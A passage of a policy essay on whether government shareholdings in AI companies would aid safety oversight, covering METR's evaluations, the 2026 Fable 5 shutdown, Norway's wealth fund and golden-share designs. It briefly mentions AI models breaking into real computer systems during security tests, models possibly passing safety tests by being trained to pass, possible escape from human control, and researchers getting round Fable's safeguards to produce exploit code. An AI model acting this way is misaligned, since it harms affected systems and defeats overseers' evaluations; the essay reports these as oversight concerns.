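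More access does not always mean that the public learns more. For a separate report in November, METR studied whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. After about 11 weeks, its researchers concluded that the company's models were improving roughly twice as fast as a year earlier. They could publish their main conclusions, but METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative.

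Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the missing details would have given other developers a "roadmap" for going faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). That is reasonable, since faster progress elsewhere could add to the danger METR was measuring. But McCandlish acknowledged that the details were also commercially valuable, and outsiders can't tell how much each motive mattered.

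METR found that Anthropic's public risk report had understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in July posed little catastrophic risk, but thought they might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold for automated research.

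Redactions are not always this damaging. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) presents a pilot study of the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally, and says it describes any redactions that mattered to its conclusions. But the companies took part voluntarily. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) contrasts METR with bank examiners, who work under much stricter standards of independence.

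Better access also can't make up for poor methods. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, points out that there is no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. A model may do well on a safety test because its training taught it how to pass. A government director reading a safety report would have no equivalent of the legal limit that a water inspector can compare a sample with.

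### Security and staff

State ownership does not guarantee good security, even though governments have experience guarding secrets. In 1996 the Department of Energy reported that Rocky Flats could not account for about 1.2 tonnes of the plutonium it should have had. Most of the gap was probably due to measurement errors and to plutonium stuck in pipes or mixed with waste. Theft of model weights could be even harder to notice than theft of plutonium, because a thief can copy the weights and leave the originals in place.

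State ownership could make it either easier or harder for staff to report problems. At Rocky Flats, engineer James Stone warned in 1982 that the pondcrete process would fail. His employer, Rockwell, used the process anyway and laid him off in 1986. He later sued on the government's behalf. A jury found against Rockwell, but in 2007 the Supreme Court denied Stone a share of the money, partly because the pondcrete blocks had failed for a different reason from the one he predicted. Few employees would report problems if they expected the same outcome.

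AI companies have also lost people who knew their safety work well. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in autumn 2026 and said that developers were not being nearly careful enough. According to thezvi's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, he argued that new rules would not be enough without a change of culture. Such employees could also take their concerns to a government director before resigning, but they would have reason to hesitate if that director wanted the company's shares to rise or needed its model for a military project.

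Outside attention seems to improve reporting more easily than it improves safety. Bizet (2017) studied French nuclear plants, where local commissions monitor the operator and inform residents. Closer monitoring led plants to follow incident-reporting rules more fully, but had no effect on how carefully they ran the reactors. The operator, EDF, was mostly state-owned at the time, but Bizet did not study the effect of its ownership.

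An increase in reported incidents can therefore be a good sign. A government shareholder that treated every report as a failure would discourage managers from reporting incidents.

### Would a government director see more?

A government director would have some rights that an outside evaluator such as METR lacks. Under Delaware law, directors may inspect company records for any purpose reasonably related to their work on the board. A government director could read the unredacted version of a risk report and ask why the company had removed a passage from the public one. Executives could also end an agreement with an evaluator more easily than they could remove a director.

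But directors mostly see what managers prepare for them. METR's six staff can work inside Anthropic's systems every day, while a director has to cover finance, hiring and lawsuits as well as safety. The Department of Energy missed the soft pondcrete blocks even though it had an office at Rocky Flats, so a director who visited for board meetings would probably miss a weak test in thousands of pages of results.

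Sometimes even the company doesn't know about all of its safety incidents. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 records of its models' activity, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which the models had broken into real computer systems during security tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the search missed a set of records, which staff found in August while collecting material for METR. Those records contained a fourth incident, from January. Until then, if a director had asked whether there were any more incidents, the company would have said no and believed it.

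Anthropic found the fourth incident because it had to gather records for someone else. It then searched 481 million records and found no other incident as serious. A government director who regularly asked for raw test records as well as summaries could also lead a company to find such incidents.

A government director would need expertise as much as access to the company's records. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and its Safety and Security Committee. He was head of safety at the US government's main AI agency until 2026 and still advises it, according to the introduction to Christiano (2026), *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*. He is not a government director, but he has the kind of background one would need. By contrast, the government's director at U.S. Steel is a lawyer. A director without technical training would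 probably need specialist staff to make good use of the records.

### Whom could the director tell?

A government director could probably share company information with the part of the government that appointed them, because Delaware courts have generally allowed investors to see the same information as their board representatives. If the Treasury appointed a director at OpenAI, it might learn about a failed safety test before the public did. A safety agency that owned no shares might still need the company's permission to see the results.

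At a listed company such as Anthropic, officials who knew about a failed safety test also could not lawfully sell the government's shares before investors heard about it, because the news could lower the share price. The government might separate the people who managed its shares from those who read the safety reports. That would also help to stop worries about the share price from influencing safety decisions.

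Telling the public would be much harder. A director who published a company's confidential test results could face a lawsuit for breach of duty. Under the Trade Secrets Act, federal employees can also go to prison for disclosing business secrets they learn through their work, unless the law permits it. A journalist who requested the results from the Treasury might not get them either, because the Freedom of Information Act exempts confidential business information.

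In 1988 Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board to oversee safety at the nuclear weapons plants. The board doesn't own the plants and can't order one to close, but its staff can inspect secret sites. It publishes its safety recommendations, except for classified details, and the energy secretary must respond publicly. In 1990 the board used this power to call for a thorough safety review of the Rocky Flats plant. A government-appointed director of an AI company who learned of a similar danger there would have no such right to warn the public.

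## What would ownership add to the power governments already have over releases?

In June 2026 the US government got Anthropic to take its two newest models offline and OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6, without owning a share in either company. Ownership would therefore add little to its power to stop a release. It could give that power a firmer legal basis and make its use harder for the public to see. A large enough stake could also let the government make a developer drop its limits on military use, which it has so far failed to do.

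| Date in 2026 | What the government did | Legal basis | What the companies did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk | A law on supply-chain security | Anthropic sued, and won in August |
| 2 June | Offered to review models before release | Executive order; voluntary | Leading developers agreed in August |
| 12 June | Restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Export-control law | Anthropic took both offline |
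| Late June | Asked for a limited launch of GPT-5.6 | None; a request | OpenAI agreed |
| 29 September | Published a safety accord | None; voluntary | Six companies signed |

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models without restrictions, but Anthropic refused to allow mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. After the dispute broke out in February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth labelled the company a supply-chain risk. The government normally reserves this label for companies from countries it regards as adversaries, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sues US Government Over Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026). The label put much more than Anthropic's own Pentagon contracts at risk, because the department wanted all military suppliers to stop doing business with the company, according to Semafor's *A US judge blocked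 the Pentagon’s designation of Anthropic*.

Anthropic sued on 9 March, arguing that the government was punishing it for its views on AI safety and had given it no chance to contest the designation. On 26 March Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, suspended the designation. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that she saw no legitimate reason to infer that a company which openly insisted on limits "might become a saboteur". On 27 August she struck the designation down. According to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026), she ruled that neither the Constitution nor the statute allowed "sweeping penalties" based mainly on Anthropic's criticism of the administration's views.

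The rulings did not oblige the Pentagon to buy anything from Anthropic. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, had said in June that the department was about two-thirds of the way through replacing the company's products, according to MeriTalk. After the August ruling he insisted that Anthropic was still a designated risk, as Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* reports. It is unclear how that fits with Lin's decision, although an appeals court in Washington had declined to suspend the Pentagon's restrictions in a separate case. The government could switch to other suppliers, but the pressure did not make Anthropic drop its two limits.

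### The June order and its secret details

Officials were already testing unreleased models by agreement with the developers. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, had worked with OpenAI and Anthropic since 2024, and it added Google, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. Tom's Hardware reported that CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments by then.

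Trump built on these agreements with an executive order on 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). Officials were to measure models' hacking abilities with classified tests, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide which models were powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer could then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, whom the government would help to choose. A draft in May had allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR (2026).

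The review is voluntary, and the order explicitly states that nothing in its section on model releases authorises a compulsory licence. But the order also leaves intact every power that other laws give to federal agencies, and the Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

The White House discussed the finished framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others on 4 August but had no plans to publish it (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). The companies at the meeting agreed to take part. The public does not know what the thresholds are, which models they cover or who the trusted partners are, according to Fortune (2026).

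### Eighteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, went only to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems. Researchers at Amazon then found a way round Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit one. Amazon took its concerns to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle*.

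On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter barred the company from giving any foreign national access to two of its models without a licence, even inside the United States, and threatened civil and criminal penalties (News Times, 2026). The ban covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had about 90 minutes to comply and no quick way to check its users' nationality, so it shut both models down for everyone.

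The two sides disagree about what led to the letter. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" and claimed that it had not taken a request to fix the problem seriously. A source close to Anthropic replied that the first call contained no details, just a request to withdraw Fable within 90 minutes. The two sides also dispute whether Anthropic's Dario Amodei was hard to reach that day.

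The administration and Anthropic also disagree about how dangerous the flaw was. Administration officials told Fox Business that it gave access to Mythos's full hacking abilities. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model the company tested could produce the same exploit, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a much weaker model. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but its account is more specific than the government's, and more than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated.

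Lutnick's letter was an "is informed" letter, a private notice that a particular company now needs an export licence. The Commerce Department sends such letters fairly regularly to companies that sell chips or chipmaking equipment to China, as Just Security notes, but it had never used one to control access to an AI model. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the legal basis uncertain for two reasons. The letter applied to foreigners from every country, but the rule it cited covers only military-intelligence users from a few countries, such as Russia and China. The department would also have to show that answering a foreigner's question counts as releasing technology, even though the user never sees the model's weights or code. The department's best argument may be that a foreign rival could train a model on enough of Fable's answers. The company Legion Legaltech challenged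 the letter in court on 23 June.

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the letter had not gone through a review by other departments and did not need one. A member asked about a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House beforehand. "It wasn't based on a phone call," Kessler answered, according to S&P Global. He said the letter rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks, but did not say what the evaluation had found.

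On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5 again. He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day with a new filter, which blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also stops more harmless requests. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its most advanced models, quick warnings about misuse, and computing power for testing. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a law firm's analysis, points out that the specific terms remain secret. The Commerce Department also kept the right to reimpose the controls, without setting criteria for doing so or offering a hearing or an appeal.

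### GPT-5.6 and the September accord

Two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to partners the government had approved. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the government had asked an American developer to restrict a model before launch. On 26 June OpenAI opened a preview to about 20 organisations (*GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*).

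OpenAI presented its cooperation as voluntary, Fortune (2026) reported, but sources told Tom's Hardware that Lutnick had phoned Sam Altman and warned him not to release the model publicly without approval. Altman told his staff in a memo that this was "not our preferred long-term model" for releases. Officials approved a wide launch on 7 July and OpenAI released the model two days later, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The preview had lasted 13 days, and it is not clear what officials needed to see before they agreed.

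After the Fable letter, any request from Lutnick carried an implied threat. Kessler came close to saying so in July, when he told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary route.

The accord of 29 September contains no such threat. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia agreed to monitor their models, have an internal team check the safeguards, use an outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee the results. The accord followed a hacking incident at Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and OpenAI faces a lawsuit over the incident. Trump called the commitments "morally binding", but Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced a way to enforce them. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, there is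 also no common auditor or testing method.

The White House published the first deadlines on 3 December. The companies are to form their internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December, and aim to hold a board committee meeting by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The committees could matter a great deal to a state shareholder because they will receive the auditors' reports, which a government director with a seat on one would see. But a company could reasonably object that an official from the government that oversees it is not independent.

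### Replaying the Fable case

Export-control law would have been the same if the government had already owned part of Anthropic when Fable came out, whatever kind of stake it held. The government might have held 5% of the shares through a passive fund, with no votes or directors. It might have held a golden share that paid nothing but required Lutnick's consent for every release. Or it might have owned half the company, as the Sanders bill proposes, with enough directors to win board votes.

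| Step | 5% passive fund | Golden share over releases | 50% with directors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Amazon tells the Treasury, as it did | Amazon warns a government that approved the launch | Directors may also hear from staff |
| Evidence | Officials and Anthropic argue over a report | Officials can demand tests before a relaunch | Directors can ask for the company's own tests |
| Decision | Lutnick sends his letter | He still needs the letter, unless the share covers withdrawals | The board orders a shutdown |
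| Appeal | A difficult federal lawsuit | A dispute over the wording of the share | Few people could sue |
| Return | Lutnick lifts the controls | He also consents as shareholder | The board decides |
| What the public learns | Anthropic's account, and leaks | The same, but perhaps less about the terms | Whatever the board lets the company announce |

Amazon's warning would probably have reached the government in every case, but the officials who received it would have had different things to lose. If Bessent had been responsible for the passive fund, he would have learned about a danger and a likely loss to the fund at the same time. The golden share would have put Lutnick's reputation at risk. Officials helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch, but nobody in government had to approve the model. With a golden share, Lutnick would have approved it on or before 9 June and found out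 within days that Amazon had got past its safeguards. He might have acted even faster to protect himself, or played down the report to avoid admitting a mistake.

Government directors could have improved the evidence, but so could CAISI, without the government owning any shares. By the evening of 12 June, Anthropic had checked that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could do what Amazon had made Fable do. A director could have asked for that comparison before anyone wrote a letter, which might have prevented the shutdown. CAISI could have run the same comparison if Lutnick had waited a day or two.

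The golden share would have been of little use in the decision on Fable, because a veto over releases can only stop a launch and Fable was already public. Unless the share also covered withdrawals, Lutnick would still have needed his export-control letter. The veto would have been much more useful for GPT-5.6, because OpenAI had not yet released it and the government's request had no legal force.

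Export controls restrict only foreigners, while a broader golden share or a board majority would let the government withdraw a model from Americans too. Americans lost access to Fable only because Anthropic could not tell which users were American. A developer that checked its users' nationality could obey a similar letter and keep serving Americans. If the government used its ownership powers instead, no court would have to decide whether a conversation with a chatbot is an export.

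An appeal was already difficult in June. Congress has exempted most export-control decisions from the law under which courts usually review federal agencies, so Anthropic would have had to argue that the department had exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. It complied and negotiated instead. If the government had held a golden share, Anthropic could have asked a court whether putting Fable back online with a new filter counted as a release. But it probably could not have challenged a refusal as unwise, because a shareholder with a veto doesn't normally have to give reasons. The First Amendment would still protect Anthropic from punishment for its opinions, but the company would have to prove that punishment was the motive, which is harder after an unexplained refusal than after a public quarrel like the one with the Pentagon.

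If the government owned half of a company, the board would be unlikely to sue over its own decision. Other shareholders might sue, but the Sanders bill would protect government directors who put public safety ahead of profit. Customers could complain that the company had broken their contracts, but they would have no government order to challenge.

The golden share would have given the government the most power when Anthropic wanted to bring Fable back, because a relaunch would presumably have needed its consent. Lutnick could have held out for more promises without worrying that a judge might reject his reading of export law. He got substantial promises without the share, so it is hard to know what else he would have asked for.

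### Would a shareholder have acted more slowly?

A government with shares in Anthropic might have hesitated to stop Fable. If a similar shutdown cut 1% from the company's $2 trillion stock-market value, a fund with a 5% stake would lose $1 billion on paper and a government that owned half the company would lose $10 billion, while a government with only the golden share would lose nothing. These losses would shrink if the share price recovered once the model returned, or if the government also owned shares in the rivals that gained Fable's customers.

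An extra $1 billion paper loss for a fund would probably not have changed Lutnick's decision. He acted three days after the launch even though the administration wanted American developers to stay ahead, and even though taking Mythos offline deprived American and allied organisations of a tool for finding flaws in their own systems. Those drawbacks were larger and more immediate than the fund's loss would have been.

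Amazon's behaviour also counts against the idea that a small stake keeps its owner quiet. Amazon was a major investor in Anthropic, with roughly 5% of the company by November and almost no votes. This made it close to the passive shareholder in the replay, yet its warning helped take Anthropic's best model off the market. But Amazon also has a cloud business, which would suffer if hackers used Fable against its customers, and it develops its own AI models. An Amazon spokesperson told Fox Business that governments often ask for the company's advice on security risks, so Amazon may not have started the conversation.

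A half-owner would be more likely to hesitate, because $10 billion is a lot to lose over an ambiguous report. Its directors would probably have asked whether other models could do the same thing, accepted that they could, and left Fable online while engineers fixed the flaw. That might have been the better decision here, since the flaw seems to have been minor. But the same reluctance would be dangerous if a later warning were serious and the company's engineers were wrong about it.

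A financial stake would probably affect a government's decision to let a model return more than its decision to withdraw it. Officials decide on an emergency shutdown within hours, before anyone has worked out what it will cost. Once the model is offline, the managers of a large stake have time to add up the losses and argue for an early return. The government would also have a weaker bargaining position, because each day it held out for better safeguards would cost both it and the company money.

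### Would the public see less?

The opposite prediction is that ownership would make control easier and less visible, because a board can stop a model without publishing an order. The government published no order in June either. The public found out because Anthropic announced the shutdown and its objections that evening, and Bloomberg published Lutnick's letter four days later. Members of Congress from both parties then demanded the legal basis and the technical evidence (Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo, *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls*, 2026), and Kessler had to answer questions at a public hearing.

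Anthropic was free to complain about the directive, and a passive 5% fund would not change that. A golden share would make complaints riskier, since the company would need the same official's consent for its next model. Export controls may already have had a slight effect of this kind. On 12 June Anthropic protested that the directive had not followed the principles of a fair and transparent process. By 30 June, when it needed the government's continued goodwill, it described a "constructive resolution" and looked forward to closer collaboration. It still called for strong regulation that applied equally to every developer. If government directors controlled the board, they could also decide what the company said about the shutdown.

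Anthropic had deployed Fable to hundreds of millions of people, so a board could have hidden the reason for its loss but not the loss itself. A model that has not yet launched is much easier to delay in secret. Outsiders learned about the request over GPT-5.6 because Altman told his staff and people familiar with his remarks told The Information. If the government had held a golden share, OpenAI might have treated its consent as one more step in preparing a launch, and customers who had never heard of the model would not have noticed a delay. The government would not have to use its veto formally, since at U.S. Steel a threat to use it was apparently enough.

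At least for golden shares and unreleased models, there is better support for the prediction that ownership would make government control less public than for the prediction that it would make control slower. A government with half the shares might do both, stopping fewer models and explaining less when it did. If years passed without a shutdown, the public could not tell whether the models were safe or the government was reluctant to act as their owner.

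### Wider access for the state, narrower access for others

In early 2026 the Pentagon wanted more freedom to use Anthropic's models than the company would allow. In June the Commerce Department restricted who else could use them. When it relaxed the controls on Mythos 5, major American companies and government agencies got the model back first (Reddie, 2026). The June executive order also gives the government access to the most capable models before other trusted partners.

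This order of access has a sound defensive reason. If a model can find flaws in the software that runs banks and power grids, the people who protect those systems need time to fix the flaws before attackers can use the model. But the NSA also breaks into foreign computer systems, and its director decides which models count as covered. Its staff could use the same head start to find flaws for their own attacks, which would give the agency a reason to keep a model from the public for longer.

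A passive fund would not change this. A golden share over releases could not directly make Anthropic accept surveillance or autonomous weapons, but an official could hint that the next model would be approved sooner if the company relaxed its limits. Anthropic could challenge that bargain in court only if it could prove that the official had offered it.

With half the shares and enough directors, the government could change Anthropic's limits itself. Lin's ruling protected Anthropic from punishment for refusing the Pentagon's terms, but it would not stop the company's own board from dropping the limits. The government would then have no need to punish the company, and the company would have no reason to sue. National defence isn't among the five goals the Sanders bill sets for government directors, but those directors could argue that a large military contract helped keep the company solvent.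 Employees who objected could resign, and the threat of losing them might be the strongest remaining check.

A share of the profits could give a government a reason to keep models available to the public. If a government that owned half of a company kept a model for its own agencies, it would lose its half of the profit from selling the model to everyone else. With a golden share that paid nothing, an official who wanted to keep a powerful model for the state would have little financial reason to release it.

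## Which terms could protect safety and openness?

A government and an AI company could agree on terms that prevent some of the harm a state stake might do. The most promising option is a golden share that pays nothing, covers a few named safety decisions and comes with a deadline. Terms that keep politicians at a distance look less reliable than they once did. Norway suspended part of its own system in November 2025, and in June 2026 the US Supreme Court removed a legal protection that several American designs depend on.

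### Fewer votes and a smaller stake

Non-voting shares would stop a president from using the government's votes to pick directors or push out a chief executive. They would also avoid a side effect of the Intel deal, in which the government's votes help managers outvote other shareholders. But the government would give up any formal say over safety. Hiru News reported in August 2026 that Norway's wealth fund, the world's largest single investor in listed companies, worries that unequal voting rights weaken independent shareholders. Officials could still make private requests, as Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick did on Intel's behalf. The government would also still profit when the company does, so the conflict between its roles as owner and regulator would remain.

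A cap on the stake reduces that conflict. In the earlier hypothetical case, delaying a model cost OpenAI $85.2 billion and avoided an accident with an expected cost to the government of $10 billion. A government that looked only at its own budget would choose the delay if it owned less than about 11.7% of the company, because its share of the loss would then be less than $10 billion. A 10% cap would be low enough. If the expected cost of the accident were $1 billion, the threshold would fall to about 1.2%, so no single cap suits every danger.

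A low cap also means less revenue. A government could avoid the cap by spreading shares among several departments or by taking warrants, as the US government did at Intel, so the cap would have to count warrants and the shares held by all departments.

### Norway's fund and its ethics council

Norway's Government Pension Fund Global invests the state's oil and gas revenue abroad and is worth about $2.3 trillion. The finance ministry sets its overall strategy, while Norges Bank, the central bank, chooses the investments and votes the shares independently. In a March 2026 white paper, the government said the fund was "not a policy tool" for anything except long-term saving.

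The Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *Management mandate for the Government Pension Fund Global* (2017) used two limits to keep the fund from controlling companies. The fund could not hold more than 10% of a company's voting shares, except in property companies, and it could not invest in companies based in Norway. The second limit makes Norway an imperfect model for the United States, because a US government fund with shares in OpenAI would own part of a company that its own government regulates.

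Norway's fund cannot invest in Norwegian companies. It owns only small stakes in foreign oil companies, and the state holds its two-thirds of Equinor, the national oil company, separately. This also weakens the argument Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders made in June on Schneier on Security that Norway's dependence on the oil companies in its fund had held back its climate policy.

A five-member Council on Ethics watches the fund's investments for problems such as serious human rights violations, severe environmental damage and the production of certain weapons. Until 2025, the council investigated companies, let them respond, and recommended that Norges Bank exclude them or keep them under observation. The bank decided, and the council then published its recommendation and reasons. The council assessed more than 1,000 cases from 2015 to 2025, and the bank excluded 88 companies on its advice,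 according to the council's own report, *The Council’s activities, 2015–2025*. The bank also excluded 65 coal companies without the council's involvement.

The council found that companies did not always follow their own policies, so it asked for risk assessments, whistleblowing reports and evidence that managers had carried out their plans. A state shareholder in an AI company could do the same, and ask for test records as well as the published safety framework.

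In the summer of 2025, on the council's advice, the fund sold its shares in several Israeli companies and in Caterpillar, an American manufacturer whose bulldozers Israel used in Gaza and the West Bank. The Trump administration protested. On 4 November parliament voted 85 to 17 to suspend ethical exclusions, according to European Pensions' *Norway’s parliament votes to suspend ethical guidelines for GPFG*. Bloomberg's *Norway Suspends Wealth Fund Ethics Rules to Shield Big Tech* (2025) reported that the old rules could have forced the fund to sell its shares in Microsoft and Amazon because of their links with Israel's war in Gaza.

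The Norwegian government denied that it was motivated by fear of upsetting the United States. Ten companies, mostly American technology giants, made up more than 20% of the value of the fund's shares, according to MyJoyOnline's *Norway's wealth fund set to overhaul ethical rules after US scrutiny*. The government argued that excluding even a few of them would reduce the diversification of a fund that pays for about a quarter of Norway's public spending. But the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *The Norwegian Pension Fund Hits Pause on Responsible Investing* argued that a large enough company was now safe from divestment whatever it did.

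Nobody knows whether the council would have recommended selling Microsoft. But Norway's parliament had let the bank exclude dozens of smaller companies, then suspended the rules when they might have forced the fund to sell some of its largest holdings. An American AI fund would be far more concentrated than Norway's, so a threat to sell OpenAI for breaking a safety rule would be even less believable.

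The Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *Interim ethical guidelines for the Government Pension Fund Global* (2026) kept the ethical criteria but took away the ethics council's power to recommend new exclusions. The council now sends Norges Bank unpublished risk assessments. By mid-October 2026, the fund had made no ethical divestments under the interim rules.

That month a government commission proposed permanently ending the council's right to recommend exclusions. It also proposed letting the fund invest in makers of nuclear weapons from allied countries that belong to the non-proliferation treaty. The council's head, Brandtzæg, said he would resign if the government adopted the proposals, according to ABC Color's *El líder del Consejo Ético que controla al fondo petrolero noruego amenaza* (2026). The government expects to present its own plans in spring 2027.

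The terms would be safer if someone besides the government and the AI company had the right to enforce them. Otherwise the two could agree to drop a rule when it became expensive. At OpenAI, the state attorneys general who already supervise its nonprofit parent might be able to do this.

### A separate owner and regulator

In an earlier edition of its guidelines on state-owned companies, the OECD advised governments to clearly separate their role as owner from their role as regulator, according to Bright Law's *Corporate governance and state-owned enterprises*. The current guidelines date from the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Guidelines on Corporate Governance of State-Owned Enterprises* (2015), which member governments revised in May 2024. They are not legally binding and probably would not cover a passive 5% stake in OpenAI, but separating the two roles makes sense for a stake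 of any size.

The Commerce Department would be a poor choice to hold the government's shares in AI companies. It already holds the Intel shares, but it also enforces export controls and houses CAISI, which tests AI models. If it held shares in OpenAI too, the same secretary would be responsible for the value of the government's stake and for deciding whether the company's next model was safe. Putting the shares in a separate fund would at least give those jobs to different people.

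If the fund is separate from the safety agency, what the fund's managers learn as shareholders may not reach the agency. The separation is also easy to evade, because both still answer to the same president.

### Can a US president dismiss the commissioners?

The Sanders bill, S.4825, would protect the fund's commissioners from dismissal without cause. The Supreme Court made that protection very doubtful 11 days after Sanders introduced the bill, when it ruled 6–3 in Trump v. Slaughter (29 June 2026) that the president could dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission at will. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that the ruling overturned a 1935 precedent and probably exposes members of dozens of other agencies to dismissal.

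The Court reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone, so the president must be able to remove anyone who uses it. Executive power includes issuing binding regulations, deciding cases inside an agency and suing on the government's behalf. On the same day, the Court upheld the protection against removal for governors of the Federal Reserve, citing the central bank's distinct history. That vote was 5–4, according to Ballotpedia.

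A commission that only held shares might claim a similar exception. Shareholder voting is not one of the powers the Court listed, and HR Dive reports that Chief Justice John Roberts left open a possible exception for officials whose work traditionally falls outside the executive branch. But the commission in the Sanders bill would use shares taken through a tax to push private companies towards goals set by Congress. That looks a lot like executive power, and the commission would have no history like the Federal Reserve's to rely on. A fund that only collected dividends would have a better case, though it would have less need for the protection.

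Fixed terms are still legal, but they alone no longer keep a commissioner in office. The Congressional Research Service suggests two other tools Congress could use, a quorum (a minimum number of members present) and a supermajority requirement for decisions. Suppose a commission has seven members, no more than four from one party, and needs five votes to act. The president's party then needs at least one vote from outside. If the president dismissed the other three members, the remaining four could not act until the Senate confirmed a replacement, though a Senate friendly to the president might quickly confirm someone more compliant.

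Congress would also have to decide whether companies can release AI models while the commission is unable to act. If every release needs the commission's consent, a shortage of members would block all new models. If releases go ahead unless the commission objects, a president could disable the veto by dismissing a few members. Automatic approval after a deadline is probably better for ordinary models, while the most dangerous ones could require explicit consent.

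### A golden share for named safety decisions

A narrow golden share could give the government a veto over four decisions: releasing a model that crosses a danger threshold, publishing its weights, weakening the company's safety framework, and closing its safety team. This would help when executives are under commercial pressure to cut corners just before a launch. The veto would not cover prices, ordinary hiring or what models tell people about politics. Because the share would pay nothing, officials would not lose money by using it.

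The safety agency could therefore hold the share. This would break the letter of the OECD rule, since the regulator would hold an ownership right, but the agency would have no profits to protect. It would also have more technical knowledge than a fund manager.

The main drawback is delay. If a model would bring in $12 billion a year, a 30-day wait would postpone about $1 billion in sales. An official might also use the wait to demand something unrelated, such as permission for military uses the company has refused. To make this harder, the terms could require a decision within 30 days, the same limit as in the June executive order, and written reasons that refer to specific test results. Independent experts could hear appeals. But an official could still make the demand privately and give a plausible safety reason in writing.

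The company could evade the share too. It might call a launch a preview, or use a dangerous model internally without releasing it. The terms could cover previews by defining a release as giving access to more than a set number of outsiders. Internal use is harder to cover, because officials would first need to know that the model existed.

### Votes, test results and observers

Publishing the government's votes would make political favours easier to spot. The Sanders bill requires publication only after the vote, but Norway's fund goes further. NewsinEnglish.no reports that the fund decided to reveal in advance how it would vote on key issues at many companies, which gives other shareholders time to respond. Publishing votes takes little effort, but officials can evade scrutiny by settling matters before they reach a vote. A public log of officials' contacts with executives would help more,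 as would published reasons for every veto and consent.

A duty to publish safety results addresses the risk that the state learns about a danger and the public does not. But attackers and competitors read the reports too, and staff may write more cautiously. Companies could evade the duty by testing less, calling a test "research", or removing the important parts of a report. The terms should therefore specify which tests the company must run and let an outside evaluator decide on redactions. The evaluator should also be free to tell readers when missing evidence would change the conclusion.

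A law could impose the same duty without the government owning any shares, as Anthropic's version of the Massachusetts bill would have done.

A board observer attends meetings and receives the papers but cannot vote. This role would suit a government that wants information without responsibility for running the company. Observers normally owe the company no fiduciary duty, so a contract could more easily let them brief a safety agency. But an observer cannot stop a bad decision, and executives can make decisions before the meeting or ask the observer to leave while they talk to their lawyers. The contract could limit such exclusions and give the observer direct access to the safety staff.

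### Taxes and licences

Schneier and Nathan Sanders, writing on Schneier on Security, propose separating two goals that Senator Sanders combined: sharing AI's wealth and influencing how companies behave. To share the wealth, they prefer taxes, such as a tax on the tokens that models process or Senator Elizabeth Warren's proposed tax on the energy that data centres use.

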